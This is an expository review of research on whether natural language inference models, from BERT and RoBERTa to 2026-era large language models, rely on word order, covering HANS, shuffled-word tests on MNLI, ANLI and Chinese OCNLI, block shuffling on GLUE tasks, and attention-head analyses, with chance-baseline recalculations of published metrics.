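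The repair was incomplete. Accuracy fell on the entailed overlap pairs, improved much less on the subsequence pairs, and reached only 13% on non-entailed passives. When passive sentences were added instead of swapped ones, accuracy on those passives was still 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have left BERT poor at handling passives. The program also mislabeled some of the new examples because it treated every swap as non-entailment, even though "The buyer met the seller" makes it likely that the seller met the buyer. These errors don't seem to have hurt MNLI accuracy.

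Min and colleagues also tried to teach BERT that no reliable inference is possible without word order, by adding training pairs in which they had shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. This did not improve accuracy on HANS, possibly because BERT can learn to treat scrambled strings as a special case without learning how to compare two grammatical sentences. Other researchers have since used HANS to test models trained to reject shuffled pairs, and models trained with the help of a biased model, one built to rely on shortcuts.

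### Negation and other cues in the hypothesis

Some words that the hypothesis writers favored indicate the label, and this shortcut, like word overlap, survives shuffling. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in a contradiction. Denying what the premise describes is an easy way to write one. "A human" goes with entailment 93% of the time, since replacing a specific word with a general one is an easy way to write something true. "Tall human" occurs 587 times, always in a neutral pair, probably because captions rarely mention height.

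Shuffling single words often separates "nobody" from "is", but "nobody" stays in the hypothesis and still points to contradiction.

Such cues are enough to label many SNLI pairs correctly. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when it had both sentences. Shuffling the premise would not affect a model that used only the hypothesis. A model with access to both sentences doesn't necessarily get 61.6% of its answers from these cues, since it may solve many of the same pairs by comparing the sentences.

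The cues are weaker in other datasets. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It reached 54.3% on MNLI but only 42% to 43% on the three rounds of ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. A stronger classifier would probably find more cues.

They then used the classifier to test whether these cues help large language models with shuffled text. They called an MNLI pair easy if the classifier got it right from the hypothesis, and hard otherwise. When they shuffled the words, the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell 10.2 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. For the smaller OLMo 3 7B, it fell 6.7 points less. When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", accuracy fell more on easy pairs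 than on hard ones, as expected if the models had been using those words. GPT-4o and the other models that the researchers could only access through a provider showed no reliable difference between easy and hard pairs on shuffled MNLI.

The cues can be removed from the training data. Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to make small changes to the premises of SNLI pairs so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. "Nobody is" then appeared equally often with entailment and contradiction in the validation set, so it no longer indicated the answer. After training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, ELECTRA-Small got both the original and edited versions right in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%, and its SNLI accuracy fell by only one point. This method targets cues in the hypothesis and might do little to make models sensitive to word order, because the edits replace words instead of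 rearranging them.

### Large language models on HANS

Larger models do much better on HANS than BERT did. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked GPT-4o whether each hypothesis followed from its premise, and it answered 82% correctly. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made no difference. They cite an earlier result of 75% for GPT-3.5. Their own BERT models averaged 52% over ten seeds and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs, which works out to about 7% accuracy on the non-entailed half.

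The researchers don't break down GPT-4o's 82% by label. But even if it got every entailed pair right, it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed ones right, so it cannot have been relying on overlap alone. When they added a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model answered "no" more often and its score rose to 87%, so many of its earlier mistakes must have been false entailments, like BERT's.

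GPT-4o was also not fine-tuned on MNLI for this test, so it had less opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts. But avoiding fine-tuning on MNLI is not enough to ensure a good score. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3% when prompted with a few examples. Amplifying the parts of the network that help it link separated words in a sentence raised this only to 54.9%. A score so close to chance could come from following the overlap heuristic or from answering almost at random.

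The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher than 82%, since they are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. All eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, including GPT-4o, got 93% to 98% right on new pairs written without the usual hypothesis cues. Those pairs were not designed to test word order, so these results are not a substitute for HANS scores.

Newer models still sometimes favor a plausible reading over the grammatical one, a weakness that HANS could also miss because its vocabulary makes every reading about equally plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduced CenterBench, a set of 9,720 test items with clauses nested inside one another. In the title's example, the cat chased the dog, though dogs usually chase cats. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were more accurate than other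 models, but they sometimes favored the plausible reading in their written reasoning and sometimes refused to give an answer because it was implausible.

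## Testing inference models on a hundred shuffles of each pair

HANS consists of specially written sentences, so it doesn't show what happens when ordinary test pairs lose their word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling each test pair 100 times and counting how often models still gave the gold label. For 98.7% of MNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave the gold label to at least one shuffle. The abstract highlights this number, but random guessing would score even higher. Other results in the paper are much better evidence that answers often stay the same after shuffling.

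### Models and test pairs

Three of the six models are transformers: the large version of RoBERTa; BART, which was pretrained to repair damaged text; and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The other three are older designs. InferSent and the BiLSTM are recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and the ConvNet combines the vectors of neighboring words. All six were trained on ordinary MNLI sentences, though in a separate experiment the transformers were trained on shuffled ones.

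The main test shuffled single words in both sentences of each pair so that no word stayed in its original place. The researchers tested both transformers they had fine-tuned themselves and publicly available versions.

The researchers excluded pairs with very short sentences. In matched MNLI, 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs remained, but in the SNLI development set only 3,697 of the 9,842 did, so the SNLI results describe a minority of unusually long pairs.

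Dropping short sentences probably didn't exaggerate the findings. Among pairs the transformers originally labeled correctly, shuffles of shorter sentences were somewhat more likely to get the gold label.

### The four measures

Sinha and colleagues count a shuffle as accepted if the model gives it the gold label of the original pair. Their measures of "permutation acceptance" start from the share of a pair's 100 shuffles that the model accepts. They then report:

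- Ω_max, the share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffle
- Ω_rand, the share of pairs with more than a third of their shuffles accepted
- P^c, the average share of shuffles accepted among pairs whose originals the model got right
- P^f, the average share accepted among pairs whose originals it got wrong

Here is a made-up example with five pairs and six shuffles of each:

| Pair | Answer to the original | Shuffles accepted |
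|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | right | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | right | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | wrong | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0 of 6 |

Four of the five pairs have at least one accepted shuffle, so Ω_max is 80%. Pairs 1, 2 and 4 each have more than a third of their shuffles accepted, so Ω_rand is 60%. Pair 3 has exactly a third accepted, which isn't enough. Among the three pairs that the model got right, it accepted 12 of 18 shuffles, so P^c is 67%.

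The written definition of P^f covers only the wrong pairs that have at least one accepted shuffle. This excludes pair 5, so P^f is 50%. Including pair 5 would lower it to 25%.

A shuffle is accepted if the model gives it the original pair's gold label, whether or not the model labeled the original pair correctly.

### Results on MNLI

The table gives the results on matched MNLI.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | At least one accepted (Ω_max) | More than a third accepted (Ω_rand) | Average accepted, originally right (P^c) | Average accepted, originally wrong (P^f) |
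|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| BART | 90.2% | 98.9% | 78.4% | 68.9% | 39.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 84.2% | 35.9% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 92.5% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| ConvNet | 63.1% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 34.0% |

When RoBERTa had labeled the original pair correctly, it gave the same answer to 70.7% of the shuffles on average. On the SNLI test set, this figure was 76.0%.

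The older models kept their correct answers more often than RoBERTa, and InferSent kept them most often. Sinha and colleagues infer that InferSent behaves more like a bag-of-words model. That is plausible, but P^c covers different pairs for each model. InferSent got only about two thirds of the originals right, and those were probably the easier ones, where the words alone often indicate the label. A fair comparison would use only pairs that all six models got right.

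### Comparing the results with chance

Sinha and colleagues present 98.7% as an improvement on RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy, achieved "merely by permuting the word order". They acknowledge that nobody could use this to get better answers, because choosing the right shuffle requires knowing the gold label in advance. In a footnote, they add that Ω_max should approach 100% as the number of shuffles grows.

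How high would it be by chance? The baselines below are calculations and do not come from the paper. Suppose that a program ignores the text and picks one of the three labels at random for each shuffle. Its chance of missing the gold label is 2/3 each time, so its chance of finding it at least once in 100 tries is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.0000000000000000025.

This is practically 100%. Eleven shuffles would already be enough for an Ω_max of 98.8%, about the same as RoBERTa's with 100.

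RoBERTa's score of 98.7% is therefore slightly below chance. The other 1.3% is about 87 pairs for which it mislabeled all 100 shuffles. A random guesser would almost never do this for even one pair, so these failures are better evidence of RoBERTa's consistency than the 98.7% is.

Ω_rand is more informative. A random guesser would give the gold label to 33.3 of the 100 shuffles on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The guesser needs at least 34 to pass the threshold and does so for about 48% of pairs. An appendix to the paper gives the threshold as 0.34 instead of one third, which raises the minimum to 35 and lowers the guesser's pass rate to about 40%. RoBERTa passes for 79.4% of pairs, far above either rate.

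The chance level for P^c is 33%, less than half of RoBERTa's 70.7%. A fixed preference for one label can't explain the difference, because a model that called every shuffle a contradiction would accept all shuffles of the contradiction pairs and none of the others, which also averages about a third. RoBERTa's answers must depend on which words are in the pair.

The same appendix provides even stronger evidence by reporting how many pairs pass stricter thresholds. On MNLI and SNLI, the models accepted all 100 shuffles for more than 10% of pairs, and InferSent and DistilBERT did so for more than 25%. This would essentially never happen by chance.

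The opposite extreme is a bag-of-words model, which gives every shuffle the same label as the original. The table compares both extremes with RoBERTa, assuming the bag-of-words model is equally accurate on the originals.

| | At least one accepted | More than a third accepted | All 100 accepted | Average accepted, originally right | Average accepted, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser (calculated) | about 100% | about 48% | about 0% | 33% | 33% |
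| Bag-of-words model (calculated) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa (measured) | 98.7% | 79.4% | over 10% | 70.7% | 38.3% |

No model in the study reached 100% and 0% on the last two measures, so none was a pure bag-of-words model. RoBERTa changed a correct answer for nearly three shuffles in ten. For 20.6% of all pairs, it accepted a third or fewer of the shuffles. RoBERTa originally got 9.4% of pairs wrong, and even if the 20.6% includes all of those, it must also include about one in eight of the pairs that RoBERTa got right. The abstract's description of the models as "largely invariant" to word order is therefore somewhat too strong for RoBERTa.

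The paper also draws attention to pairs that a model got wrong in their normal order but right after some shuffles. These pairs are weak evidence that shuffling uncovers an ability the model otherwise fails to use, because a disturbance that changes a wrong answer will sometimes produce the right one. On average, RoBERTa labelled 38.3% of the shuffles of such a pair correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This average, P^f, leaves out wrong pairs with no accepted shuffles, and including them could bring it as low as 33.0%.

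### Accuracy over all shuffles

None of the four measures is ordinary accuracy on shuffled text, meaning the share of all shuffles that get the gold label, but they determine it closely:

accuracy on shuffles = A × P^c + d × P^f

Here A is accuracy on the originals, and d is the share of pairs that the model got wrong in their original order but accepted in at least one shuffle. For RoBERTa, d must be between 8.1% (98.7% − 90.6%) and 9.4% (all the pairs it got wrong), which gives an accuracy of 67% to 68%. The same calculation works for the other models.

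| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy over all shuffles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.6% | 67–68% |
| BART | 90.2% | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 68–69% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 64–68% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 62–65% |
| ConvNet | 63.1% | 59–61% |

The best model beats the worst by more than 27 points on normal sentences, but all the models are within about ten points of one another on shuffled ones. Shuffling lowers RoBERTa's score by around 23 points, to about the same level as InferSent's, which falls very little.

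These scores are also close to the 64.8% that Williams and colleagues' simple bag-of-words model reached on matched MNLI. The comparison is rough because their score includes short sentences, but it suggests that the words alone are enough for about two thirds of MNLI pairs, and that RoBERTa gets most of these right in any order but needs the word order for much of the rest. If so, the high acceptance rates are due in large part to MNLI and don't show that RoBERTa ignores word order when it is available.

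### ANLI

ANLI should be harder to solve from words alone, since its writers were trying to fool a model. RoBERTa, trained only on MNLI, did poorly on it even before shuffling:

| ANLI round | Accuracy on originals | At least one accepted | More than a third accepted | Average accepted, originally right | Accuracy over all shuffles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 89.7% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 30–33% |
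| 2 | 27.1% | 88.9% | 35.9% | 46.5% | 31–34% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 90.2% | 39.7% | 48.0% | 32–35% |

Sinha and colleagues compare the 45.6% in the first round with the 89.7% and describe "drastically increased cross-dataset generalization" from reordering words. The chance baseline for the 89.7% is again about 100%, so there is no such gain. Over all shuffles, RoBERTa's accuracy in the first round falls to about chance.

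In the second and third rounds, accuracy rises slightly, from 27% to between 31% and 35%. ANLI's test pairs had already fooled a model, so a similar model tends to start below chance (33%) on them. Almost any disturbance that changes some of its answers will then move the score up toward chance, so the rise probably has little to do with language.

The share of pairs with more than a third of their shuffles accepted is below the random guesser's 48%, even though overall accuracy is about the same. RoBERTa tends to give the same answer to different shuffles of a pair, so many pairs have either a high or a low share of accepted shuffles, and fewer have a share just above one third. Its answers are partly stable on ANLI too, but the stable answer is often wrong.

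These results can't show whether ANLI requires more attention to word order than MNLI, because a model that can't do the task on normal sentences has little accuracy to lose when their words are shuffled.

### Confidence on shuffled pairs

A model that recognized a shuffled pair as unclear could still pick the gold label, but with low confidence. To check this, Sinha and colleagues measured the entropy of the three label probabilities:

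H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Entropy is 0 when a model is certain of one label and highest, at 1.10, when it gives all three labels equal probability. Probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% give an entropy of 0.23, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08.

On MNLI and SNLI, the transformers were usually confident on accepted shuffles, as their low entropy shows. BART was the most confident of the three. DistilBERT was about as confident as RoBERTa despite being less accurate, which suggests that model size is not the main cause of this confidence. The older models were less confident.

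This rules out the possibility that the transformers give the labels equal odds on shuffled pairs and then happen to pick the right one. The researchers also cite it as evidence that the acceptance rates are more than luck, but confidence can't establish that, because a model that gave each shuffle an arbitrary label with 95% confidence would still score like a random guesser. Comparing Ω_rand and P^c with chance does rule out luck.

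The measurement also covers only accepted shuffles. A model might be less confident when shuffling changes its answer, which would be a useful warning sign in practice. High confidence is not very surprising, since fine-tuning rewards confident answers and these models had never seen a shuffled sentence. The researchers later trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled sentences.

### Chinese pairs and shuffled hypotheses

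The study repeated the main test in Mandarin with OCNLI, the Original Chinese Natural Language Inference corpus. A Chinese RoBERTa trained on it produced much the same pattern as the English one:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | At least one accepted | More than a third accepted | Average accepted, originally right | Average accepted, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.4% | 98.8% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 33.9% |
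| InferSent | 57.3% | 93.1% | 61.5% | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| BiLSTM | 56.6% | 96.3% | 61.1% | 70.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNet | 40.7% | 75.2% | 42.6% | 80.8% | 19.9% |

The formula above gives the Chinese RoBERTa an accuracy of about 64% over all shuffles, 14 points below its score on normal text. The effect is therefore not limited to English. But Mandarin, like English, relies heavily on word order to show who did what, so we can learn little from the replication about languages that mark this with word endings.

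In another variation, Sinha and colleagues shuffled only the hypothesis. RoBERTa and BART then accepted a larger share of shuffles on average, as expected with the premise intact. Ω_max hardly changed on MNLI and SNLI, but this is uninformative because it was already close to 100%.

On ANLI, however, Ω_max was lower with an intact premise than with both sentences shuffled, which would be odd if the measure tracked understanding. This is probably because the model's answers vary less between shuffles when the premise is intact, so it has fewer chances to hit the gold label. A model can score higher on Ω_max by giving inconsistent answers as well as by keeping the correct one, which is another reason not to rely on the measure.

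### Word order and syntax

Sinha and colleagues conclude, partly from their small test with two experts, that the models don't yet "know syntax" the way people do. They argue that a model that knows English syntax must at least be sensitive to word order.

*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) objects that word order is only one of several signs of a sentence's structure. In "chases the cats the dog", the verb ending shows that the dog is doing the chasing, because "the cats" would need "chase". A model that gets this right after shuffling may be using grammar. Chen and colleagues later found that RoBERTa kept its answer more often when the original order was easier to recover, which fits this view.

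The objection is sound, but it probably explains only some of the accepted shuffles. A program that knows no grammar can label many MNLI pairs from their words, and acceptance rates would be the same whether RoBERTa had worked out who chased whom or had noticed a "not" in the hypothesis. The objection also doesn't cover pairs like "Jon speaks but Bob does not", where no verb ending shows who speaks.

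### Large language models in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a related test on large language models in November 2026. They shuffled single words in both sentences and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance remained:

R = (accuracy on shuffled pairs − 1/3) / (accuracy on normal pairs − 1/3)

An R of 100% means no loss, and 0% means a drop to chance. Shuffling can also make a model favor one label for nearly everything, so they first subtracted each label's average score to keep that bias from counting as lost information.

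| Model | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32% | 18% |

On the same scale, the 2021 results for RoBERTa work out to about 60% on MNLI. The newer models seem to lose more when the words are shuffled, but the studies differ. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on MNLI, while the newer models only received instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also kept short sentences, let words stay in place by chance, and used one shuffle per pair instead of 100. The six models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026, which usually reason before answering.

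Even so, these models give shuffled MNLI pairs the gold label much more often than chance would. OLMo 3 32B, which gets about 90% of normal pairs right, would get a little over 60% of the shuffled ones.

The ANLI column helps fill the gap left by the 2021 study because these models, unlike RoBERTa trained on MNLI, can do the task. Their average accuracies on unshuffled ANLI pairs range from 51% to 75%. Qwen3.8-27B scores 75%, but it keeps only 15% of its advantage over chance (R) when the words are shuffled, which lowers its accuracy to roughly 40%. It keeps about three times as much on MNLI, so how insensitive to word order a model appears depends heavily on the dataset.

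## Shuffling one sentence in blocks of one, two and three words

*UnNatural Language Inference* shuffled both sentences in its main test, while two other studies changed only one. Pham and colleagues varied the length of the shuffled blocks, and Gupta and colleagues sorted, reversed or shuffled the hypothesis. On inference tasks, BERT-type models kept about three quarters or more of their answers. But on some of these tasks, a model that rejected every shuffled sentence would still score 50%.

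### Tasks and selection

Pham and colleagues took their tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Three of them matter here:

- RTE: does the premise, usually a paragraph, entail the hypothesis?
- QNLI: does a passage contain the answer to a question? The labels are again "entailment" and "not entailment".
- CoLA: is a single sentence grammatically acceptable?

They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on each task. They shuffled the hypothesis in RTE, the question in QNLI and the only sentence in CoLA. Before shuffling, they selected examples separately for each model:

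1. Keep an example only if the text to be shuffled is a single sentence of more than three words.
2. Keep it only if the model labels the original correctly.
3. Remove random examples of the more common label until both labels are equally common.

Every model therefore starts at 100%, and always giving the same label would score 50%. For RoBERTa, 5,000 of the 5,463 QNLI examples remained, but only 144 of the 277 RTE pairs did.

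### The word-order sensitivity score

To compare tasks, Pham and colleagues define a sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the percentage of examples that the model still labels correctly after shuffling, and b is the percentage expected by chance. With two balanced labels, b is 50. When single words in the RTE hypotheses were shuffled, the three models still got 75.69% right on average, so

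s = (100 − 75.69) / (100 − 50) = 24.31 / 50 ≈ 0.49.

A bag-of-words model would score 0, and a model whose performance fell to chance would score 1. On RTE, shuffling single words removed about half of the models' advantage over chance.

The table gives averages over the three models and ten shuffles, with s in brackets.

| Task | Blocks of 1 word | Blocks of 2 words | Blocks of 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
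| QNLI | 89.42% (0.21) | 93.85% (0.12) | 95.32% (0.09) |
| RTE | 75.69% (0.49) | 81.89% (0.36) | 85.18% (0.30) |
| CoLA | 50.69% (0.99) | 53.98% (0.92) | 56.36% (0.87) |

CoLA serves as a control. Models fine-tuned on it fell to 50% accuracy because they called nearly every shuffled sentence unacceptable, which matched the original label for half of the examples. Their average confidence was 95%. The same pretrained models can therefore detect shuffling when fine-tuning rewards it, and Pham and colleagues later used this finding to make other models more sensitive. The insensitivity on RTE and QNLI must come mostly from fine-tuning on those tasks.

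The models keep more of their original answers when the blocks are longer. A bag-of-words model would keep 100% in every column, so these models make some use of word order within short phrases. The larger version of RoBERTa showed the same pattern on RTE, keeping 73.85%, 80.42% and 83.75% of its answers with blocks of one, two and three words. RTE has so few pairs that the margin of error is up to about seven points, so these figures don't show that model size matters.

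Pham and colleagues conclude that most models trained on GLUE behave much like bag-of-words models. Their conclusion fits QNLI better than RTE. But QNLI is less like ordinary inference, because a question makes no claim. A passage that mentions Phillips, Apollo and managing probably answers a question containing those words, whatever their order.

They also tested RoBERTa on ANLI, which has three labels, so b is 33.33. The base version kept 57.74% of its correct answers with single words shuffled, 66.63% with blocks of two and 69.04% with blocks of three, which gives sensitivity scores of 0.63, 0.50 and 0.46. Word order mattered more than on RTE, although the model got only 51% of ANLI right before any shuffling.

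### Block length and large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ran their test on large language models with blocks of two and three words, again shuffling both sentences. The table lists R, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after shuffling, for these blocks and for single words. For a model with 100% accuracy before shuffling, R is 1 − s.

| Model | MNLI, blocks of 1 / 2 / 3 | ANLI, blocks of 1 / 2 / 3 |
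|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 / 65 / 72% | 2 / 15 / 20% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52 / 64 / 70% | 2 / 12 / 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 / 61 / 69% | 15 / 27 / 34% |
| GPT-4o | 46 / not tested / 64% | 26 / not tested / 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 / not tested / 55% | 21 / not tested / 33% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 / 40 / 50% | 18 / 23 / 32% |

Every model performs better with longer blocks on both datasets. For OLMo 3 32B on MNLI, shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words recovers about 40% of the performance lost to shuffling. On ANLI, no model keeps half of its advantage with blocks of three. ANLI's premises are short passages, so shuffling in blocks of three still moves related phrases far apart, and its hypotheses contain fewer cues that survive shuffling.

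### When the negative label also means rejection

For RTE and QNLI, Pham and colleagues treat "not entailment" as the option for rejecting a shuffled input. If the original answer was already "not entailment", a model that ignores the shuffling gives the same answer as one that notices it and rejects the input. This is true of half of the examples, so only the entailed pairs can be used to distinguish the two kinds of model.

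Very different behavior could therefore produce the 75.69% on RTE:

| | Entailed pairs kept | Non-entailed pairs kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that changes both answers equally often | 75.69% | 75.69% | 75.69% |
| Model that only ever changes to "not entailment" | 51.38% | 100% | 75.69% |

The second model would reject nearly half of the shuffled hypotheses that it had accepted in normal order, which is much closer to what Pham and colleagues want.

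The published averages don't separate the labels, but RoBERTa's answers to five different shuffles of each example give some information about each label. On RTE, it was right all five times for 90 of the 144 pairs (62.5%). At most 72 of these were non-entailed, so it answered "entailment" every time for at least 18 of the 72 entailed pairs. On QNLI, it did so for 1,776 of the 2,500 entailed examples (71%). It was right all five times for 79.6% of QNLI examples overall, which implies about 88% for the non-entailed ones. RoBERTa therefore seems to lean toward answering "not entailment" after shuffling, but it still answers "entailment" for most of the entailed QNLI examples.

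Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for large language models' drift toward one label, which can be large on RTE too. After they deleted the nouns, Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer to 90% of the pairs, compared with 51% on normal text. The correction recovered about 10 points of accuracy.

### Selecting only correct answers

Using only examples the model originally answered correctly makes the tasks easier to compare, and Chen and colleagues did the same to exclude errors with other causes. But shuffling can then only lower the score, because the sample leaves out any example where shuffling would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

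A correct answer also doesn't show that the model understood the pair. RoBERTa labeled 59 of 131 non-entailed RTE pairs as entailments, so some of its correct "entailment" answers probably came from a general tendency to give that label. Such an answer could stay the same after shuffling without showing much about the model's sensitivity to word order. However, the models were less confident on RTE (81%) than on QNLI (98%), and uncertain answers are easier to change. Part of the difference in sensitivity between the two tasks may therefore come from how well the models had learned them.

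Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on normal RTE and then shuffled both sentences of every test pair. Accuracy over all pairs fell from 70.8% to 57.2%, not far above the 53% that a model would get by always answering "entailment". BERT, XLM-R (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and ModernBERT (a newer design) scored between 50% and 58%. Most correct answers can stay correct after a shuffle even when accuracy falls close to chance, because the models were not very accurate before the shuffle.

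### Swapping two nouns

Pham and colleagues also tried swapping only two random nouns in the sentence. They intended this as a harder test, since the result is often still grammatical but means something else. The models kept 85.86% of their correct answers on RTE and 94.31% on QNLI, roughly the same shares as with three-word blocks.

In one QNLI example, the swap turned a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" The passage gives the time Phillips spent managing Apollo, but RoBERTa still predicted "entailment" with 99% confidence.

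Nobody annotated the new pairs, so 85.86% is not an error rate. Swapping nouns in a hypothesis that doesn't follow from the premise usually produces another that doesn't follow. Some swaps preserve the meaning, for example when "and" joins the two nouns. If the models kept all of their "not entailment" answers, they kept about 72% of their "entailment" answers. Many of those are probably mistakes, but the number can't be determined without annotations.

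The swapped sentences may also be less grammatical than intended. CoLA models kept only 71.75% of their correct answers after a swap. If they still rejected every unacceptable sentence, they must have rejected more than half of the acceptable ones. A swap can make a sentence less grammatical by breaking up a phrase such as "lung cancer", as in the paper's own example, "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A model that keeps its answer may be treating the sentence as a garbled version of the original.

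An earlier paper, *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018), provides the missing labels. It used SNLI captions as premises and swapped each caption's subject and object to make the hypothesis. For a sample of 100 pairs, people chose contradiction 84% of the time, neutral 14% and entailment 2%. Seven models that predate BERT classified 85% to 99.7% of all 971 pairs as entailment. A second test attached the same adjective to one noun in the premise and to another in the hypothesis. People labeled 88% of these pairs neutral, while the models classified 55% to 99.9% of them as entailment.

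These are clear errors, and they support Pham and colleagues' interpretation of their own swaps. They don't show how often BERT makes the same mistake on RTE, because the models and sentences differ.

As with the HANS pairs, the line between neutral and contradiction is unclear for swaps. *Understanding Roles and Entities* (Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral, 2019) labels the pair "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle" neutral, though it is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event. BERT-large, trained on SNLI, scored only 20.8% on test data that contained such swaps along with some identical pairs. The score doesn't show whether BERT answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for the swaps, and "contradiction" would be defensible. RTE avoids this dispute because it counts both neutral and contradiction as "not entailment".

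Word meanings may help explain why models miss some swaps. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) describes a small classifier trained to tell subjects from objects using BERT's internal vectors. When the researchers moved words by at most two places, the classifier still worked well on nouns in typical roles, but its accuracy fell close to chance on nouns in unusual roles. A person is a more typical manager than a space program, so the words "Phillips", "manage" and "Apollo" suggest the original roles even after a swap.

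### Which words and attention heads the models used

Pham and colleagues used LIME to find out which words mattered to the model. LIME hides random words and measures how the model's confidence changes, so a word is important if hiding it usually changes that confidence a lot. They compared the average importance of words before and after shuffling, using 100 examples per task that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in all five shuffles.

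Average word importance fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks, including QNLI. This suggests that on QNLI each word contributes about as much in a scrambled question as in a normal one. But shuffling had never changed the answer in the examples used, so the finding may not hold for questions whose word order mattered. The average could also stay the same even if different words became important.

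They then looked for a mechanism inside RoBERTa. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side and can link different words. The search covered the 1,776 entailed QNLI examples that had survived all five shuffles:

1. Shuffle the question and run the model.
2. For each of the 144 heads, find the three strongest links from a question word to a passage word.
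3. Pick the head whose linked words are most alike in spelling, such as "manage" and "managed".
4. Run the original question and check whether the same head still links matching words.

In 1,590 examples, the best attention head linked three pairs of words that differed by at most four letters in total. In 1,453 of these, it also did so for the original question. Only 15 heads were involved, mostly in the first three layers, and three of them accounted for 87% of the cases. The same three heads also did most of the matching on RTE and two paraphrase tasks, probably because all the models came from the same pretrained RoBERTa.

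Turning off these 15 heads lowered accuracy on unshuffled QNLI examples from 100% to 75.5%, while turning off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. RoBERTa therefore depends on the matching heads. They work the same way in any word order, which helps explain why shuffling has so little effect.

With the heads turned off, accuracy in a mixed sample was 91% on entailed examples and, by implication, only about 65% on the others. Under a simple overlap rule, the heads would only supply evidence for entailment, so turning them off should mainly hurt the entailed examples. RoBERTa may instead need the heads mostly to detect that a question and a passage don't match. The heads alone also don't show that the model takes a shortcut, because matching words is a sensible first step for a model that goes on to use their order.

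Newer models have attention heads that do more than match words. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found heads in four large language models that reliably tracked who acted on whom. The models' overall sentence representations reflected this information only weakly, and much less than people's similarity judgments did. A model can therefore extract the roles in a sentence without giving them much weight in its answer.

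### Sorting, reversing and shuffling the hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on normal MNLI, by changing the word order of the hypothesis and leaving the premise intact. They measured agreement, the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer as before the change, right or wrong. Agreement therefore avoids the selection problem but doesn't measure accuracy.

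| Change to the hypothesis | Same answer as before | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted alphabetically | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Words in reverse order | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Words shuffled | 79.4% | 94.9% |

Choosing labels at random would give 33% agreement. Average confidence on normal pairs was 98.3%, so shuffling the hypothesis lowered it by only three or four points. Crowd workers, however, judged about 94% to 96% of the shuffled sentences invalid. BERT and the larger version of RoBERTa gave similar results, with agreement between 74% and 82%.

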